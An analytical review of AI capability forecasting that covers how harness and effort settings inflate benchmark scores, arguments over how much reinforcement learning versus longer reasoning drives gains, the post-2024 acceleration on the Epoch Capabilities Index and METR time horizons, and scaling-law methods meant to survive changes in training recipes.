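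Changing the harness made an even larger difference than changing the effort setting. At medium effort, it raised the score by 60 points and cut the cost by 60%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compression. OpenAI's announcement of the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), opens with the 99.9% score. A forecaster who compared that figure with an older model's score under the Standard harness would greatly overestimate the effect of training.

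### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord argues that RL has raised scores mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. Sonnet 3.7's scores fell roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the tokens it used. The older model's distance below this line is the gain from RL at a fixed answer length. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers, which on MATH level 5 were up to 30 times as long.

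| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord examines how much models could improve with more RL compute. His main evidence is two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

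By the same rule, using ten times as much RL compute helps about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord found that this roughly matched the differences between o1 and o3 and between o3 and GPT-5, assuming each model used about ten times as much RL compute as the one before.

He then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times as much pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, gives about the same gain as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a million times as much RL compute for that gain.

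Scaling up RL was nevertheless worthwhile at first because developers were using so little of it. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that most further gains from RL would need ever longer answers, so the cost of using models would rise by orders of magnitude.

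His forecast for the pace of progress is more moderate than this might suggest. In February 2026, he estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that growing compute would boost AI progress about half as much as it had since 2020. He expected progress to slow slightly in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, though he allowed that a new way of using compute might prevent this.

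### The replies

The split between RL and longer answers depends on how one treats a gain that needs both. Ord attributes all of the gain from longer reasoning to inference, but the base model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that RL lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. To estimate what RL added to a model's best score, one could count all 34 points on MATH level 5. Ord's split is more useful for estimating how much of the improvement users have to pay for each time they use the model.

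Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested the reasoning model with its thinking turned off and divided the gain about evenly between RL training and thinking. Ord objected that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of its apparent RL gain came from longer answers. His objection is fair, but his own figures come from one pair of models and three maths and science tests.

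The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weaker. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, though at much lower compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce 10,000-fold to 100-fold, so a better algorithm could make the estimate much too high. However, scores in the ScaleRL experiments levelled off as RL continued.

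Epoch AI's other objection is that high inference costs don't last. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On the maths benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million for the same score. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend. Even if costs fall, Ord's point partly holds, because a new capability can still be very expensive when it first appears.

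### What later models show

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test because it came out after this exchange. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, both at max effort. On an index of coding tasks, Astra scored 67, two points higher than Sol, using a third of the tokens at about the same cost. On a broader index, both models scored 61 and Astra used about 10% fewer tokens, but OpenAI had set its prices at 2.5 times Sol's, and each task cost 75% more.

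OpenAI reports a similar improvement on computer-use tasks. On the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, a time estimated by simulating its speed, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

Models can evidently improve without writing longer answers, at least on coding and computer use. This counts against a forecast that progress will come almost entirely from more inference. The coding result is still consistent with Ord's estimate of the effect of RL compute. By his rule, a tenfold increase in RL would cut the tokens needed for a given score by about two thirds, which is close to that result. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together and doesn't say how much compute went into each, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from RL.

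Models also improve at a fixed output length by reasoning better within a single forward pass, without writing anything out. Epoch AI says this ability is growing rapidly and that RL does not seem to be the cause. Larger or better pretrained models may explain it, which would be a reason to doubt that pretraining has stopped producing gains.

It is too early to judge Ord's forecast for 2027. Astra's results show little sign of slowing in 2026, and they include a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4. Ord partly explains this by arguing that developers apply RL mostly to tasks with checkable answers, so benchmarks now overstate progress on other tasks. He also expected that higher inference spending could keep scores rising on tests that ignore cost. Forecasters can check that second explanation only if the scores are reported with their costs.

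### Reporting a score

Yang and colleagues define a success rate as a property of a model together with its inference procedure, tasks, available information, environment, harness and budget. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy figures are hard to compare when researchers don't specify the procedure. A forecaster who uses a score should state:

- **Effort:** the exact model version and its effort setting.
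- **Budget:** the limit on tokens, the number actually used, and the cost at the prices of the day. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models often stopped well before their limit.
- **Tools and harness:** what the model could run or look up, and what it could remember between steps.
- **Attempts:** how many answers the model generated, how it or the software picked one, and what happened when that step failed. A Pass@16 score, for example, assumes perfect picking.

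Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports the index score of 61 together with the max effort setting, 42 million output tokens and a cost of $1.67 per task.

Costs can reverse a conclusion about which model to use. On maths problems in Yang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one attempt, at $0.05 per problem. Generating three answers and judging them raised its score to 86.7% and its cost to $0.18. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% with one attempt for $0.10, so Flash with extra inference cost more than Opus and was still less accurate. On programming, Flash did better than Opus with one attempt, at half the cost.

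### When spending looks like better training

Suppose two models have the same training compute and the same inference curve, with scores rising 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, as in Ord's reading of the o1 graph. At their highest settings, the older model uses 10,000 tokens per question and scores 45%, while the newer model can use 100,000 and scores 75%. The newer model would also have scored 45% at 10,000 tokens.

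On a chart of best scores against training compute, the 30-point gain from a tenfold increase in tokens looks like a more efficient training recipe, because training compute stayed the same. If 1,000 times as much inference is worth 100 times as much training, the tenfold increase in tokens is worth about 4.6 times as much training compute. The forecaster would record a compute multiplier of 4.6, roughly equal to a year's growth in frontier training compute, although the recipe had not improved. Projecting that gain forward would assume that developers keep raising the token limit tenfold with each model.

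Comparing models at their best settings can also hide an improvement. On the coding index, this comparison puts Astra only two points ahead of Sol and leaves out that Astra uses two-thirds fewer tokens.

Comparing models at equal token counts avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't account for larger models using more compute per token. Comparing them at equal cost partly corrects for this, but cost also depends on how the developer sets prices. Astra's pricing made it look worse on the broader index than its token use alone would suggest.

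A fit with both training and inference compute as inputs would be better, but developers don't choose the two independently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes them together and finds that, with repeated sampling, the best use of compute is to train a model on more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Models built for heavy inference may therefore also be trained differently, so the two effects are hard to separate if each model has only one published score. Testing every model at several token budgets helps because it varies inference compute while keeping training fixed.

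## How far the capability trend moved after 2024

Better data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, RL and longer reasoning can all raise the score that developers get from a given amount of training compute. Developers adopted them within a few years of each other, and the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started to rise faster, as expected. Among models without reasoning training, the highest score had been rising by about 6 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 162.5 in the spring of 2029. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so a forecaster who extended the old line would have predicted that score almost three years too late.

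### One bend or two lines

To describe the change, Epoch AI first took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It fitted a line with a single bend to those 17, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and choosing the one that left the smallest errors. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, it fitted one line to 10 record-setting models without reasoning training and another to 13 reasoning models.

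| | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Earlier rate (points a year) | 8.3 (90% interval 6 to 11) | 6 |
| Later rate (points a year) | 15.5 (13 to 18) | 14 |
| Time of the change | 8 April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |
| Sudden jump | none allowed | 4.7 points |

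The evidence for the bend is good but not overwhelming. Under BIC, a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, the odds were about 6 to 1 in favor of a bent line over a straight one, and the bent line scored better in about 80% of resampled datasets.

The dates differ mainly because a bent line is continuous. Reasoning models started well above the older trend, and a continuous line can reach that height by September 2024 only if it steepens earlier. Epoch AI's two separate lines, when extended, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. One would therefore expect a fitted bend in April even if nothing had changed until September.

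The earlier rates differ because the two analyses start at different dates. The first includes models from before 2023, so it counts the large gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The second starts with GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above the line Epoch AI fitted through it and its successors. A high starting score makes the fitted line flatter.

The two descriptions agree much better on how far the trend moved. By December 2025, the bent line was about 12 points above the continuation of its earlier slope, and the reasoning line about 14 points above that of the non-reasoning line. Both continuations are guesses about what developers would have achieved without the change. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so its non-reasoning line ends there.

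### Eight curves on four measures

A curve that fits past scores well may still predict new ones badly. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how accurately they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, often only four or five points, and measured its error on later models, mainly those from the next six months. Then it added one more observation, refitted the curve, and repeated the test until it ran out of data.

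The simplest of the eight curves was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line with one break allowed, at whatever date fitted best. The other five steepened smoothly and ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI ran the test on four measures:

- the ECI
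- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not aimed their RL at such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

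The result is weaker support for any particular forecast than it may seem. Several smoothly steepening curves did almost as well as the two lines, and dropping a single model sometimes changed the ranking. Curves that nearly tie over two or three years of data can give completely different predictions for 2028. Fitting the two lines also requires knowing which models are reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted the second line in June 2024, when there were none. The two lines describe the break well, but the test doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted it.

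The three measures that accelerated mostly test maths and programming, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three measures also cover largely the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### Progress before the first reasoning model

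OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If reasoning models caused the whole acceleration, models without reasoning training should have kept improving at the earlier rate.

The non-reasoning models' average gain of 6 points a year combines a very slow year with a fast one. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points in the first year after GPT-4, then by 11 in the next, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The slow year may partly be measurement error, since GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. The fast year is less likely to be measurement error, because the top of Claude 3 Opus's interval is 6 points below the bottom of GPT-4.5's.

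METR's time horizons show a similar early rise. In the data Epoch AI used for its first analysis, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview reached only 22. An updated Sonnet, also without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October.

Something other than long written-out reasoning was evidently improving capability by then. The candidates include better data and RL on coding problems with checkable answers, which developers can use without training a model to reason at length. Distillation is a less likely explanation for Sonnet, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its training did not involve any larger or more expensive model.

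Two fits of a bent line to much the same METR data date the change more than half a year apart, so we can't tell from the date which new technique was responsible. One fit, to the record-setting models, puts the bend in February or March 2024, well before o1-preview. When this fit was repeated many times, each time without a random fifth of the models, half of the dates fell between late February and early May. Epoch AI's fit to METR's horizons puts the bend in October 2024, with a 40% increase in the rate of improvement.

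The time-horizon scale may have distorted the dates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

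The best models were in this flat stretch from GPT-4's release until the autumn of 2024, so small improvements in ability could have produced the rapid gains of early 2024. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the longest horizon rose from 30 minutes to almost 5 hours, doubling about every four months. The flat stretch can't explain these later gains, because they came on a part of the scale where gains are harder. Correcting for Fithian's result would therefore weaken the case for a break in the trend in early 2024 and strengthen the case for one later that year.

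Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. METR treats the time a task takes people as exactly known, even when few people attempted it or nobody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

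### How much of the rise compute can explain

All these trends plot scores against time, and training compute was growing throughout. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that training GPT-5, released 29 months later, took about 6.6 × 10^25, only about three times as much. Over those 29 months, the highest ECI score rose by 24 points.

In the earlier comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 10.7 points between the two smaller sizes and 4.6 between the two larger ones. At those rates, a threefold increase would add 2 to 5 points, or about a tenth to a fifth of the 24-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The compute estimates are very uncertain, but even with the lowest plausible figure for GPT-4, the highest for GPT-5 and the higher rate, compute would explain only 15 of the 24 points.

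At the same rates, 4.5-fold annual growth in frontier training compute would add 3 to 7 points a year to the index, which could account for most of the pace before 2024. For compute alone to add 14 points a year, it would have to grow about 20-fold a year at the steeper rate and more than 1,000-fold at the shallower one, and there is no evidence that it grew nearly that fast.

Individual models fit the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training, over seven times as much as GPT-5, yet it scored 3 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the original GPT-4 by more than 13 points with about a fifth of the training compute.

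The gains from compute and recipe can't be completely separated, because some recipe improvements help more at larger scale. The three Llama models also share one recipe from 2024, and a newer recipe might gain more or less from extra compute. Still, most of the acceleration must have come from changes in how developers trained and ran their models.

Dividing that remainder among RL, inference compute and written-out reasoning is much harder. All three increased together, so a trend over time can't separate their effects, however many models it includes. Separating them requires closer comparisons, such as DeepSeek-V3 with R1, or one model at several token budgets.

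WeirdML V2, which restricts how much a model can do while solving a task, shows no acceleration. One would expect this if longer work with tools and repeated attempts had produced much of the gain elsewhere, but also if RL had mostly improved the skills that developers trained for.

### Whether the faster pace will last

The speed-up could be temporary. RL started from a low base, and Ord argues that it becomes much more expensive to expand once it uses as much compute as pretraining. For these reasons, some forecasters expected the pre-2024 pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through RL, rather than to extra research effort.

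If time horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, then returned to the old pace, they would remain about 11 times longer than on the old trend. A forecaster who assumed the faster pace was permanent would overestimate time horizons in later years, but one who went back to the old trend line would underestimate them in every year.

If the low base were the main reason for the faster pace, progress should have begun to slow once RL compute was no longer small relative to pretraining compute. Some developers may have reached that point early. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and xAI's July 2025 launch presentation for Grok 4 implied that the model used equal amounts for both.

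The index shows no slowdown over the following year. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the pace had dropped back to 6 points a year at the start of 2026, the record would have been about 158.6 when Anthropic released Fable 5, which is below that model's 90% interval (159.3 to 165.8).

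No model had broken that record by September 2026, when the trend line had reached 165.2. A pause of that length is not unusual. The record did not rise for more than three months between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it rose by only 0.3 points in the three months after GPT-5. Fable 5's score was still just inside the 90% range that Epoch AI had calculated for the next record-setting model.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places on the index. If the fitted line holds, the record should be about 169 in early December 2026, with a range of 165 to 175. A record below 165 by then would be the first real sign of a slowdown.

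METR's data up to 2025 also fit a gradual speed-up better than a single burst. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that greatly expanded RL might produce horizons of 8 hours by August 2025, but he saw no very large jumps despite large increases in RL. This counts against the idea that the first big expansion of RL produced most of the available gain.

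The evidence therefore suggests that there was no quick return to the old pace. A slower fade in RL's early gains would be hard to see, because a new source of progress could replace them and keep the index on the same straight line. AI's own contribution to research may already be such a source. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025.

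### Why the newest models are harder to measure

Time horizons can no longer be used to measure very precisely how far the capability trend moved after 2024. A reliable estimate requires a sufficient number of long tasks which the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged that its task suite, revised in January 2026, still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would rise from about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and for many of the longest tasks METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year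 of progress, so a forecaster couldn't tell from this estimate whether the trend had stalled or sped up sharply.

METR added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

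Longer tasks help with the shortage of failures, but a program can't mark judgment tasks. METR needs experts to mark them, and the experts' ratings are coarse. On evaluation design, METR placed the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models have clearly improved, but two verbal ratings don't give a rate to compare with 14 points a year on the ECI.

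Models' performance on ordinary work raises further doubts about what high scores on the index measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate. These horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured for the same models on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict.

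The size of these gaps depends on Naam's conversion, which covers a range where METR's estimates are very uncertain. His comparison also uses only four months of data from one company, which is a short period for measuring a trend, and the data begin two years too late to show whether progress on real work sped up in 2024. But the comparison is still a good reason not to treat the post-2024 slope as the pace at which AI is taking over whole jobs.

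Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, forecasters will keep getting their clearest trend lines from the tasks that developers can most easily use for RL.

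## Forecasting methods meant to survive a change of recipe

Forecasters have four main ways to protect a scaling fit against changes in how developers train models. They can add the recipe to the fit, predict one score from a model's other scores, fit the best scores at each level of compute instead of the average, or borrow methods that economists use when patterns in their data suddenly change. Each method works for some kinds of change but not others.

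### How often scores follow a curve at all

A forecasting method has to work within one recipe before it can survive a change of recipe. In the 2025 re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues, forecasting worked within one recipe for only 39% of 46 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The 39% figure is a reasonable starting estimate when a forecaster knows nothing else about a benchmark, but it depends on what counts as predictable. The team required a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and classed S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate.

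The trend on a task can also differ between studies. The same team compared ten tasks that appeared in two earlier studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores improved smoothly as loss fell in one study but went up and down in the other, which gave models fewer answer options and differed in several other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but showed one in the study with a wider range. Some of the 61% may therefore reflect poor measurement, and the team acknowledges that better techniques could make more tasks predictable.

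Two methods from 2026 support that hope. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the scores and losses of open models to extrapolate accuracy directly. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws.

The other method deals with small models that get almost every question wrong, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) creates a trend by giving models part of the solution. On GSM8K, models in the Delphi family scored near zero until about 10^22 FLOP. When the team revealed half the words of a worked solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both compute and hint size, so the team could fit one surface to the small models' results and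 use it to predict accuracy without a hint.

In the most accurate version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. Using runs of at most 10^20 FLOP, this version predicted a score within 3 points of the true 25.9% for a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. An ordinary fit to the same runs was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison left out cases in which even the smallest model scored above zero, where an ordinary fit would probably have done better.

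Hinting, like the RL curve of Khatri and colleagues, works within a family of models that share a recipe. It could raise the 39% considerably, but it can't predict what happens when the next model has a different recipe.

### Adding the recipe to the fit

One remedy is to include details of the training recipe in the data used for forecasting. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) catalogued 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Besides parameters and training tokens, they recorded architectural choices, such as the type of position encoding, and the shares of web text, code, books and other sources in the training data.

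Many developers don't publish their data mix, so the team estimated it from the models' output. Each model generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts with no prompt, and a classifier sorted them by type. For models with a known mix, the estimated share of web text had a 0.92 correlation with the actual share.

The team predicted benchmark scores with a large set of small decision trees. Each tree sorts models into groups by criteria such as whether code makes up more than a fifth of the training data, then predicts a score for each group. Adding recipe variables lowered the error on all the benchmarks, by 3% to 28%. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the average error fell from 9.5 percentage points to 6.9.

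On GSM8K, most of the improvement over a conventional fit came from the flexible trees. A log-linear fit to parameters and tokens had an error of 11.0 points. Trees with the same two inputs had an error of 6.0, and adding the recipe variables lowered it to 5.1. But the trees are also the part of the method that extrapolates worst, because their predictions stay flat beyond the largest value in the data. The team says the method is meant for interpolation, within roughly 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion training tokens, is far outside that range.

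The test was also easier than forecasting. The team repeatedly held out a third of the models, without splitting them by date, and predicted their scores from the rest. The data used for the fit could therefore include models newer than a held-out model or closely related to it, so the test measured how well the method interpolates among known models.

The method can handle a change of coefficient or exponent if the ingredient responsible already varied among past models. For example, it suggested that a moderate share of code in the training data helps with programming and does little harm to other language tasks, and the team largely confirmed this by training new models with 460 million parameters. But the method can't handle an entirely new ingredient, because no regression can estimate the effect of a variable that never varied. In a database of models from 2023, a column for RL for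 reasoning would have contained a zero in every row. The team also excluded mixture-of-experts and post-trained models, so its results don't cover two of the largest recent changes.

Even with a complete database, a forecaster would have to predict next year's recipe before using it to predict next year's scores.

### Predicting one score from others

Another approach avoids describing the recipe and looks at what it produced. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks. They use three relations:

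- Standard benchmarks: B_i ≈ γ_i·S
- Compute: S ≈ θ_f·log C + ν_f
- The task to predict: log(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β·S + α

S is a short list of capability numbers for each model, B_i is its error on standard benchmark i, and E is its error on the task of interest. C is training compute. For each family f of models with the same recipe, θ_f and ν_f determine how efficiently compute is turned into capability. The weights β and α are the same for every family.

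A change of recipe therefore affects only the middle relation, between compute and S. If one family needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain S and a more efficient family needs 10^22, the method predicts the same score on the new task for both, because the prediction depends on S, not compute. The method is therefore robust to changes in the coefficient and exponent. It is also robust to uncounted inputs, such as a teacher model, as long as they raise all scores together.

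The team estimated S with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmark scores that vary most across models. In data on 77 base models from 21 families, the top combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the top three together for about 97%.

The team fitted the relations to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Predictions from S were much more accurate than those from compute, even on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. The team also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released later. This was a fair test on new models, but it ended on 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so it did not cover the most important change in recipe.

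*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports a separate test on 19 hard reasoning tasks. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of results on that task and predicted the rest. The average squared error, on transformed scores, was 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for model size alone. Kearns's own model, which combines size with underlying capabilities and allows for measurement error, had an error of 1.16, but the difference from Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant. Without one task that had very large errors, the averages for Ruan and colleagues' method and for size alone fall to 0.99 and 2.35, almost the same ratio as before.

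These tests start with a model that already exists and has benchmark scores. Forecasting future models requires predicting S as well. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this by fitting older models and predicting newer ones, using 38 models in all. It adjusted compute for overtraining by calculating the least compute that would have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The table gives the typical error for the best models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Elo is a rating based on which of two answers users prefer.

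| Intermediate measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Main capability component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasts based on release date did better than those based on compute whenever they went through an intermediate measure. Release date is a proxy for the combined effect of growing compute and improving recipes, at their average past pace. A forecast based on dates therefore stays accurate through steady, small recipe changes but fails if the pace changes. The backtest had little chance of detecting such a failure because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

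In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87% with the best available harnesses. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 33% with their simple harness and 62% with the best public one. The forecasters warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than they predicted.

This approach fails when a new recipe changes how scores relate to one another. If developers train on tasks that resemble one benchmark, its score rises and so does the estimate of S, but other abilities may not improve. RL for reasoning can also change how scores relate. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on maths improved planning in one model and harmed it in another. Ruan and colleagues found an early case in Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic data. These models began to benefit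 from written-out reasoning at a lower level of capability than other models did, but gained less from it as capability grew.

### Fitting the boundary instead of the average

Many models score below what their compute allows because their developers made mistakes or had other goals. An average over all models therefore mixes what a given amount of compute makes possible with how often developers achieve it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a capability boundary, the score that only the best 2% of models at a given compute exceed.

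Their method is quantile regression. If a model's score y is above the boundary q, the penalty is 0.98·(y − q). If it is below, the penalty is 0.02·(q − y). A model above the line therefore costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, which pushes the line up until only about 2% of models remain above. The team slightly smooths the point where the two penalties meet, and gives the boundary an S shape:

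q = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lower limit, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and β set the position and steepness of the rise. Since β can't be negative, the boundary never falls as compute grows. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on MATH level 5.

The team divided thousands of open models, most of them post-trained by many developers, into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next, which covered about three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

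This is less impressive than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100%, so even a boundary that is far too high misses the target by only 2 points. The test mainly catches boundaries that are too low. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped boundary. The team also tested only models within the range of compute used for the fit, so the result gives no evidence about what ten times as much compute would achieve. It is good evidence that the best scores at a given compute were fairly stable from one quarter to the next on those four benchmarks.

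A longer check used about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of these models still scored below the boundaries fitted to the older data. The main exception was MATH level 5, where the boundary had also moved in the quarterly tests.

In a separate fit by model size and date, the estimated boundary on MATH level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Part of this may come from longer training, since a 13-billion-parameter model uses 7.5 times as much compute if it trains on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. But 10^24 FLOP is enough to train such a model on about 13 trillion tokens, and the boundary fitted to all the leaderboard data gives only 0.54 on MATH level 5 for that compute. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects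 better recipes.

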